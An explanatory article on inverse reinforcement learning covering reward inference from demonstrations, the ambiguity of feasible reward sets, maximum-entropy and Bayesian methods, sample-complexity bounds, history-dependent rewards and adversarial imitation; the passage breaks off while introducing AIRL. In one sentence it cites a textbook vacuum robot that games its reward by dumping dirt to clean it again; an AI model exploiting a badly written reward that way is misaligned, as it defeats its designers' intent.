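# Hierarchical and Symbolic Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

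## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to do, and how do the standard methods work?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, which defines what counts as doing well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts with recorded behaviour, such as that of a driver or a pilot, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

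The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and the first algorithms followed in 2000. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that include predicting the routes of taxi drivers and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights. The standard methods suit simple rewards, but for complex ones they can need too much computation, data or both. One response is to restrict the reward to a structured form, such as a hierarchy of subtasks, a finite automaton, a logical formula or a short program. These structured methods take many of their techniques from the standard ones.

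### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

Most IRL research starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count less. In a grid world, for example, the states are the cells, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the transition probabilities describe how often a move succeeds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In a standard MDP, the reward also depends only on the current state and action.

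A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect by starting there and following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\Big]$$

Value and reward can come apart, since a state that pays nothing now may lead to states that pay a lot. Writing $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, an optimal policy chooses in every state an action with the highest $Q^*$. Finding such a policy for a known reward is planning, and the usual planning methods rest on a recursion:

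$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

One standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess at $Q^*$ and applies the right-hand side over and over until the numbers settle.

In IRL, the reward function in this model is unknown. The learner is given $S$, $A$, $T$, $\gamma$ and a set of demonstrations, and must find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Each demonstration $\tau$ is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by the person or agent under study. The classical version assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees every state and action without error, which are strong assumptions when studying a person.

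### Why not copy the behaviour directly?

Behaviour cloning is a simpler alternative that treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a map from states to actions, without using a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare it with inverse reinforcement learning using the example of a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might reproduce the expert's right turn at a particular intersection, but it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. A learned reward might capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. Small errors in a cloned policy also carry the robot into states that the expert never showed, where its errors get larger.

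Arora and Doshi argue that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effect of each action, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays the same and the agent can use it to plan again. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tested IRL on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of which only a few carried reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing. The IRL method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a learner that repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere. The test favoured IRL, because the true reward had exactly the form that the IRL method assumed.

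The other motive is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for "driving well". A badly written reward can also go wrong in ways its author did not foresee. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, therefore took an interest in IRL as a way for machines to learn human goals from human behaviour. Russell has been the most prominent advocate of this approach. For this purpose, the inferred reward has to capture what people actually want, not just reproduce their behaviour.

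### Too many rewards fit

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstrated behaviour, because every policy then has value zero and is therefore optimal.

It is only the most extreme of many such solutions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. For a reward that depends only on the state, the derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture, takes it from the definition of optimality. Call the demonstrator's action in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent picks, so $a_1$ is optimal exactly when it leads to next states at least as valuable as any alternative does, or $P_{a_1}V^{\pi}\ge P_aV^{\pi}$. Since $V^{\pi}=R+\gamma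 P_{a_1}V^{\pi}$, the value is $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and substituting gives

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

These are linear inequalities in $R$. The zero reward satisfies them, as does any positive multiple of a solution. The solutions form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. More data does not narrow this set to a single reward, because the inequalities already use the entire policy. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) likewise notes that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward.

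Every IRL method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell chose the reward that maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action, summed over all states, minus a penalty on large rewards. They find it with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The rule rejects the zero reward, whose gaps are all zero, whenever another reward scores higher. But Ng and Russell called the rule a heuristic, and nothing guarantees that the demonstrator's own reward has the widest gaps.

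### Rewards as weighted features

A table with a separate reward for each state soon becomes unwieldy. Ng and Russell also considered rewards built from features, and Abbeel and Ng made this form the centre of their method. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a situation, such as whether the car has just hit another one. With $k$ features collected in a vector $\phi(s)$, the reward is a weighted sum, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, and the learner has to find only the $k$ weights. The value of a policy, averaged over starting states, then splits into two factors:

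$$V(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$, the policy's feature expectations, contains how much of each feature the policy accumulates. Two policies with nearly the same feature expectations earn nearly the same reward under any weights of bounded size. So a learner can do as well as the expert, without knowing the expert's weights, by matching the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$, which it can estimate by averaging over the demonstrations.

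Abbeel and Ng's algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the reward weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the margin falls below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and so performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed grow only slightly faster than the number of features and don't depend on the number of states.

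Abbeel and Ng also tested the method in a driving simulator, using 15 features that recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 rounds the algorithm had produced policies that reproduced every style. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the "nice" style and +0.23 for the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. These weights are sensible, but Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. Their guarantee covers only performance in the environment where the learner trained. The argument for IRL over copying was that a reward can be reused in other environments, which requires the weights themselves to be right.

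### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Real people take wrong turns. If the learner assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, a single slip can rule out the true reward. The common remedy is to assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value times a constant:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a;R)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a';R)\big)}$$

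Good actions are likely, bad ones are possible, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta=0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect optimality. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when $\beta=1$ and over 99 per cent of the time when $\beta=5$. (Some authors, Arora and Doshi among them, divide by the constant instead of multiplying, so that a larger one means more randomness.)

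Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir built Bayesian IRL on this model in 2007. Their method starts from a prior $P(R)$, a probability for each candidate reward before any data, and updates it on the set of demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,R)$$

The result is a probability distribution over rewards, which preserves the ambiguity about which reward is correct. Rewards are continuous, so the algorithm can't score them all. Instead, it takes a random walk through the space of rewards and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. It has to solve the MDP again to find $Q^*$ for each candidate on the walk.

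Maximum-entropy IRL puts the exponential on whole trajectories instead of single actions. Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for noisy records of real driving. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average feature counts, and the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most random one, so that it adds no preference beyond what the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

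$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\big(w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big),\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(w\cdot\phi(\tau')\big)$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a better route is exponentially more likely than a worse one. If outcomes are uncertain, the formula also includes the transition probabilities along the route.

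The learner then chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $w\cdot\hat\mu-\log Z(w)$, with $\hat\mu$ their average feature counts. Differentiating $\log Z(w)$ yields the feature counts that the model itself expects, so the gradient, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also presents it, is a plain difference:

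$$\nabla_w=\hat\mu-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[\phi(\tau)\big]$$

If the demonstrators use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. With one feature per state, the gradient is the difference between the demonstrators' visits to each state and the model's predicted visits, so learning stops when the two counts match.

Under either noisy model, the all-zero reward predicts purely random behaviour, which the data will usually contradict, so it no longer explains everything. Other ambiguities remain. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes three models of the demonstrator (optimal, Boltzmann-rational, and a close relative of maximum entropy), and under each of them many rewards are compatible with the same policy.

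### The loop the methods share

Arora and Doshi fit many IRL methods into one template:

1. Propose a reward function.
2. Plan under it, to find the behaviour it would produce.
3. Compare that behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the reward and go back to planning.

The planning problem in the middle is called the inner loop. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves it to find a new optimal policy each round. Bayesian IRL solves it to compute $Q^*$ for each candidate reward, and maximum-entropy IRL solves it to compute the expected feature counts. Ng and Russell's linear program avoids it only because the learner already has the demonstrator's complete policy, which is rarely the case when the learner has only recordings. Each pass through the inner loop requires solving a full reinforcement learning or planning problem, so the computation IRL needs grows quickly with the size of the task.

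### A patrol through a hallway

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) describes a small task that shows a different kind of difficulty. An agent in a 3 by 3 grid has four possible moves. Some cells are rooms, labelled A, B, C and D, and the rest are hallway. The agent must repeatedly patrol the rooms in the order A, B, C, D, crossing the hallway to get from one room to the next.

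In the hallway cell between A and B, an agent that has just left A should step towards B, but an agent that has just finished a round at D should step towards A. Because the right move depends on the last room visited, the patrol has a history-dependent reward, which depends on earlier events as well as the current state and action.

None of the methods above can express such a reward if the states are just the nine cells. If the demonstrator makes opposite moves from the same cell, a learner that assumes optimality must conclude that both moves are equally good, and one that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats them as noise. Maximum-entropy IRL with one feature per cell also fails. When moves always succeed, an agent that walks a full round backwards visits each cell as often as one that walks it forwards, so the model gives the forbidden order the same probability as the correct one. Features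 that include the action can distinguish the two directions, but they still assign one fixed reward to each move in each cell, whatever the agent did before.

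## Why does the standard approach become infeasible when the reward is complex?

A complex reward depends on many facts at once, on how those facts combine, or on what happened earlier. A reward for tidying a house, for example, depends on where every object is, and perhaps also on whether the robot washed the dishes before putting them away. With such a reward, planning in the inner loop of standard IRL takes more computation, and the learner has to collect more data, track more of the past, and consider more candidate rewards. Restricting the reward can remove one of these problems without reducing the others.

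### Planning again for every candidate

Arora and Doshi point out that solving the MDP takes up most of the time in each round of IRL. That time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state.

Suppose a robot moves among nine cells and must keep track of whether each of 20 objects is in its place. This problem has $9\times 2^{20}$ states, or about 9.4 million, which value iteration can handle. With 40 objects it has about 10 trillion, and storing one number per state would take around 80 terabytes. Continuous quantities also produce too many states, because the planner usually has to divide them into discrete steps. A robot arm with six joints, each divided into 100 positions, has $10^{12}$ states, not counting joint speeds.

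Standard IRL repeats the planning for each candidate reward. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the error by the discount factor, so with $\gamma=0.99$ it takes about 690 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold. Thirty rounds of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would need some 20,000 sweeps, and a Bayesian random walk through thousands of rewards would need millions. Some later methods plan less often or less exactly, but the number of states remains a problem.

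Maximum-entropy IRL has a further difficulty because its formula sums over all trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with their length. When the total reward is a sum of separate rewards for each step, a program can compute the sum over trajectories state by state without listing them, and the computation time is again polynomial in the number of states. This doesn't work for a history-dependent reward unless the state includes the relevant history. Arora and Doshi describe a variant that assigns probabilities to deterministic policies instead, so trajectory length no longer matters. However, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies, which is 262,144 for a nine-cell grid with four moves and a number with nearly 10,000 digits for the 128 by 128 grid that Abbeel and Ng used.

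### How much data the learner needs

The learner often has to estimate the transition probabilities by trying actions and recording what happens. Below, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples are enough when the learner already has the demonstrator's complete policy. They started from Ng and Russell's inequalities, one for each state and alternative action, which a reward must satisfy to make the policy optimal. Estimating the transition probabilities introduces small errors into the coefficients of these inequalities. Suppose that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, satisfies every inequality by a margin of at least $m$. Then, with errors of up to $m/2$, the reward that their method finds still makes the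 policy optimal in the real environment. If some of the inequalities can be satisfied only with equality, even the smallest error can leave the problem without a solution, and no finite number of samples guarantees success.

With a positive margin, the number of samples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{S^2}{m^2}\,\log(SA).$$

This is an upper bound on the number of samples needed, so fewer may be enough. Its constants are also very loose. The full formula gives about 340 billion samples for 95 per cent confidence in a problem with nine states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching each state from the start in one step. The margin can also shrink as the problem grows. If the only reward is at a distant goal, a wrong action far from that goal reduces the discounted return very little, but the margin has to hold in every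 state.

A lower bound is more informative about what is impossible. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, considered a learner that explores an unknown environment in episodes of $H$ steps and must then judge how well any given reward fits the demonstrations. To judge every possible reward to within an error $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, it needs at least on the order of

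$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

episodes in the worst case. Metelli and colleagues had proved a bound of the same order in 2023 for estimating the feasible reward set. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term in $S^2$. Each of the $SA$ pairs of state and action has its own probabilities for up to $S$ next states, and a learner that must be ready for any reward can't ignore any of them. One more yes-or-no variable in the description of a state doubles $S$ and so roughly quadruples this term. Ten more variables multiply it by about a million.

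The $S^2$ factor arises because the learner must be prepared for every possible reward. If it has to evaluate only one reward, the corresponding bound is $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, which is linear in $S$. Restricting the class of rewards can therefore greatly reduce the exploration needed, although the learner must still gather information about the environment.

These figures count exploration, which a robot can often do in simulation. Demonstrations usually cost more, because a person has to provide them. A calculation in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows how rare situations drive up their number. Say the demonstrator visits $K$ different states, and the rarest appears in a fraction $p$ of the demonstrations. The chance that $N$ demonstrations miss at least one of these states is at most $K(1-p)^N$, so it falls below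 $\delta$ once

$$N\;\ge\;\frac1p\log\frac K\delta .$$

With 100 states, the rarest of which appears in 1 per cent of demonstrations, about 760 demonstrations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing every state. If the rarest appears in only one of every 10,000 demonstrations, about 76,000 are needed. The required number grows slowly with the number of states $K$, but a complex reward often depends on rare situations, such as an ambulance approaching a driver.

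Exploration can't fully replace demonstrations either. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives separate lower bounds for exploration and demonstrations. Even when the learner can interact with the environment, the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the variability of the expert's results and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated gap in performance.

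### What memory costs

In the hallway patrol, the right move depends on where the agent has been. A learner that doesn't know which past events matter could, in principle, treat every history as a separate situation. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on learning such rewards, calls the behaviour that needs explaining a "history policy", a rule whose input can be an arbitrarily long trajectory.

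With four possible moves, there are $4^{20}$ sequences of 20 moves, or about $10^{12}$. No set of recordings could cover them. But the patrol requires remembering only the last room visited, which has four possible values. Four memory values, nine cells and 20 time steps make 720 situations. If the patrol goes on indefinitely, the time step doesn't matter and 36 situations are enough.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In its setting, the demonstrator's actions depend on the whole past, and the learner must reproduce the probability of every possible total reward. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations are too few in the worst case for any algorithm, even one that knows both the environment and the reward. For nine states and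 20 steps, that is about $10^{17}$ demonstrations.

The remedy has two parts. The first relaxes the goal, so that putting probability on a slightly wrong total counts as a small error rather than a complete miss. The second limits the policy's memory to the reward collected so far, with each step's reward rounded to a multiple of a small number $\theta$. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the running total takes only about $H/\theta$ values, and the rounding shifts the distribution of totals by at most $H\theta$. With 20 steps and $\theta=0.05$, there are about 400 values and the error is at most one point out of 20. Without rounding, the number of possible totals can reach $(SA)^{H-1}$, which makes the complexity exponential again.

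A running total would even work for the patrol. If each correct arrival earns one point, the agent can work out which room comes next from the number of points it has. However, the learner can keep this total only if it knows the reward, which in IRL it has to find. It must therefore learn what to remember as well as what to reward. A finite automaton is one compact form for such a memory, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes reward machines as automata that compress the past into a current node.

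### The number of candidate rewards

In a weighted sum of features, each feature affects the reward in the same way whatever the values of the others. But a driver may like speed on a motorway and avoid it near a school. Separate weights for "fast" and "near a school" can't represent this preference, so the reward needs a third feature for the combination.

The number of possible feature combinations grows quickly. A plain weighted sum of $k$ yes-or-no features has $k$ weights. Giving every pair its own weight adds $k(k-1)/2$ more, which is 190 for 20 features. If any group of features may interact, there are $2^k$ weights, or about a million for 20 features.

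The learner might instead assume that a single rule triggers the reward, such as "door closed and light off". Each feature is then either required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant, so $k$ features give $3^k$ possible rules. For 20 features, that is about 3.5 billion rules, which would take 110 years to test if each required one second of planning.

When the unknowns are weights, the learner can follow a gradient, as maximum-entropy IRL does, and improve all the weights at once. The choice of a rule is discrete and has no gradient, so the learner needs another way to search the possible rules without trying every one, and that search can itself be very hard. Some early methods built up combinations of features step by step. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) discusses a 2010 method by Levine and colleagues that constructs logical conjunctions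 of simple features. It worked well in MDPs with discrete states, but someone had to design the simple features by hand, it did not suit continuous states, and the true reward had to be expressible as such conjunctions. Because of these limits, many researchers returned to specifying all the features by hand or turned to neural networks.

### Linear structure and the feasible reward set

An obvious response to large numbers of states is to assume that a few known features describe everything that matters. In a linear MDP, $d$ features determine both the reward and the transition probabilities:

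$$R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta,\qquad T(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\theta$ or $\mu$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this assumption allows algorithms whose data needs depend on $d$ and not on the number of states, $S$. Lazzati and colleagues proved that to estimate the feasible reward set, the learner must still, in the worst case, observe the demonstrator's choice in a number of states proportional to $S$.

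The proof uses a one-step problem with $S$ equally likely starting states and two actions. The only feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the first action gives a reward of $\theta$ in every state and the second gives a reward of 0. The learner has to find every value of $\theta$ that fits the demonstrator's behaviour.

If the demonstrator takes the first action in every state, any $\theta\ge 0$ fits. If it takes the second action in just one state, that state requires $\theta\le 0$ while the others still require $\theta\ge 0$, so the feasible set shrinks to $\theta=0$, the zero reward. With a million states, a learner that has checked 999,999 and seen only the first action still can't tell which feasible set is correct. This holds even though the proof lets the learner query the demonstrator's action in any state, which is much easier than waiting for that state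 to appear in a recording.

Requiring similar states to have similar features doesn't help, because the features in this example are already identical across states. The learner needs some assumption about how the demonstrator's choices in one state carry over to others. If it already knows the complete policy, the dependence on $S$ disappears. Linear structure limits the reward and the dynamics, but the demonstrator's policy can still differ in any single state, and every such difference affects the feasible set. Linear structure can therefore make good behaviour efficient to find without making it any easier to find every reward that explains observed behaviour.

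*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the theorem to other ways of simplifying large environments and to suboptimal demonstrators. The result for suboptimal demonstrators is weaker. Suppose the demonstrator may fall short of the best possible score by up to $U$, and $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator makes no exception, the feasible values of $\theta$ run from $-U$ to 1. With one exception, they run from $-SU/(S-1)$ to 1, provided that $S$ is at least $1/U$. For a million states and $U=0.1$, the two ranges differ by one ten-millionth, so the learner has to check every state only if it needs that much precision.

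Observing more demonstrators can make the feasible set smaller. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the set for several suboptimal demonstrators, proves that it shrinks as demonstrators are added, and gives an algorithm that uses recorded data and works in large environments. A smaller set identifies the reward more precisely, but describing the set exactly can still depend on choices in rarely visited states.

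### An easier question

Lazzati and colleagues responded to their own theorem by changing the goal. Membership of the feasible set is all or nothing: a reward under which the demonstrator is almost optimal fails in the same way as one under which the demonstrator does terribly. They replaced it with a sliding scale, which they call rewards compatibility. For a reward $r$, let $J^*(r)$ be the best expected total that any policy can achieve and $J^E(r)$ the total that the demonstrator achieves. The non-compatibility of $r$ is the difference,

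$$\overline{C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^E(r).$$

It is zero exactly when $r$ belongs to the feasible set.

In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup, valuing the three at 1, 0.99 and −1. A reward that values them at 0.99, 1 and −1 falls outside the feasible set because it puts the cake slightly ahead, but its non-compatibility is only 0.01. A reward that gives −1 to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup is also outside the set, with a non-compatibility of 2.

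The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates this quantity for any candidate reward. It first explores the environment without a reward to learn how actions lead to states. When it receives a candidate reward, it adds up that reward along each demonstration and averages the totals to estimate $J^E(r)$. It then plans with its exploration data to estimate $J^*(r)$. If the difference between the two estimates is below a chosen threshold, it accepts the reward.

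An average is much less sensitive to single states than the feasible set is. In the one-step example, an exception in one state out of a million changes the demonstrator's average score by a millionth of $\theta$, so the learner can safely miss it. Lazzati and colleagues proved the following upper bounds for a learner that must be ready for any reward in the class, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

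| What is linear in $d$ known features | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ |
| The reward | $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ |
| The reward and the transitions | $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ |

With a linear reward, the bound on demonstrations no longer depends on the number of states $S$, but the exploration bound is unchanged. $S$ drops out of both columns only when the transitions are linear too. Task length still matters, since doubling $H$ multiplies the exploration in the last row by 32. Without any linear structure, the exploration bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

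The easier question also has a less informative answer. The zero reward still always passes. Dividing a reward by 1,000 divides its non-compatibility by 1,000, so even the soup-lover's reward passes if its numbers are small enough. A threshold is therefore meaningful only when the candidates share a scale. (Lazzati and colleagues also describe a multiplicative version of the measure.) The test also can't detect mistakes about options that the demonstrator never takes. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup has a non-compatibility of 0.01, the same as the nearly correct one, even though it ranks the cake and the soup in the wrong order.

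CATY-IRL also doesn't search for candidate rewards. It evaluates one proposed reward at a time and plans again for each, so checking all 3.5 billion possible rules over 20 features would still take 3.5 billion planning runs. The 2024 paper contains theory but no experiments, and it describes the assumptions of linear MDPs as too strong for many real applications.

### Newer bounds and what they assume

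*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the best recent guarantees for recovering the reward itself. It studies maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a noisy demonstrator, with a reward that is linear in $d$ known features. When the demonstrator fits this model and actions have deterministic outcomes, the squared error in the feature weights falls roughly as $d/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, and so does the mismatch between the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's. Earlier guarantees for how well the learned reward fits the behaviour improved only with the square root of $n$, so a tenfold improvement took 100 times as many demonstrations, instead of ten times as many. The new rate doesn't depend on the number of states, and the demonstrations don't need to cover every state. The error measure largely discounts changes in the weights that barely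 affect behaviour, so individual weights can be inaccurate even when the measured error is small.

This is consistent with the theorem about the feasible set, which rests on a different assumption about the demonstrator. In the one-step example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ takes the first action with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ in every state, so each observation is evidence about $\theta$, whichever state it comes from. If the true $\theta$ is 1, 400 observations estimate it with a standard error of about 0.11. The learner can combine observations across states because it treats an exception in one state as noise, so it will miss any reason the demonstrator had for the exception.

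Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can do substantially better than $d/n$ on the weights when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, there are two natural ways to fit the reward. Maximising the probability of the demonstrator's actions appears to use the data best, but the optimisation problem is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck at a poor answer. Comparing the demonstrator's score with the best achievable score keeps the problem convex but may require more demonstrations. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be both optimal in its use of data and computationally tractable, even for small problems with a finite table of states.

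All the bounds in terms of $d$ also assume that the learner knows the features from the start. If a reward depends on 20 yes-or-no facts and every combination may have its own weight, then $d$ is about a million, the same as the number of states that those facts define, so replacing $S$ by $d$ doesn't lower the bounds. They are small only when a short list of features captures the reward.

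## How far can the problem be scaled without giving the reward any structure?

A researcher can represent the reward with a neural network, a flexible function with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, rather than a short list of features. Between 2016 and 2023, methods that did this replaced the full planning run in the learner's inner loop with steps that need much less computation, and they reached environments with hundreds of millions of states. Current methods build on these results.

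### Fitting reward and value together

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, avoided planning with a change of variable. Their network outputs the sum of a state's reward and its discounted optimal value, $f(s)=r(s)+\gamma V^*(s)$. If the agent collects the reward on arriving in a state, the other quantities follow directly:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s'),\qquad r(s)=f(s)-\gamma\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

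Any $f$ gives a reward and the exact optimal values for that reward, so training only has to adjust $f$ until a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would probably have taken the recorded actions.

On a grid of 9,025 cells, the method took 3.3 seconds per training step and maximum-entropy IRL took 5.8 hours, though differences in programming may explain some of the gap. Li and Burdick also used the method to study patients with spinal cord injuries, describing the patients' shifts of weight with 80,000 states. They estimated that 100 training steps would take about a minute with this method and two to four weeks with others.

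The learner still needs the transition probabilities, at least around the recorded states. Faster computation also did not solve the shortage of data, and a flexible reward can fit chance features of a small set of recordings. In tests where Li and Burdick knew the true reward, the learned reward's correlation with it peaked and then fell, even as the fit to the demonstrations kept improving.

### Adversarial imitation

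Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did without both hand-made features and known transition probabilities. Their method, GAIL, trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the expert. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
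2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these pairs better from the expert's.
3. Use the discriminator's output as a reward, and adjust the policy slightly to earn more of it.

Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give a short derivation of why this works. Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner take action $a$ in state $s$. The best possible discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, so

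$$\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the expert does something three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the learner does it three times as often, the reward is about −1.1. The policy moves towards whatever the expert does more often until the frequencies match. (GAIL itself uses $-\log(1-D)$, which also rises with $D$.) Abbeel and Ng's method matched the expert only on chosen features, whereas GAIL trains the policy to match the frequency of every state-action pair.

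Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The hardest used a humanoid body with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. From 80 recordings of about 50 steps each, GAIL scored about 10,200, slightly above the expert's 9,575. Behaviour cloning scored about 1,400, and a method limited to linear combinations of features scored about 5,100. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

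GAIL needs few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. The 80 humanoid demonstrations contain about 4,000 state-action pairs, while training used 75 million (1,500 rounds of 50,000). A real robot taking 20 actions a second would have to move continuously for 43 days to collect that many. GAIL also doesn't produce a usable reward function. Once the learner matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so every action gets the same reward.

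Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives. Their method, AIRL, gives it the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

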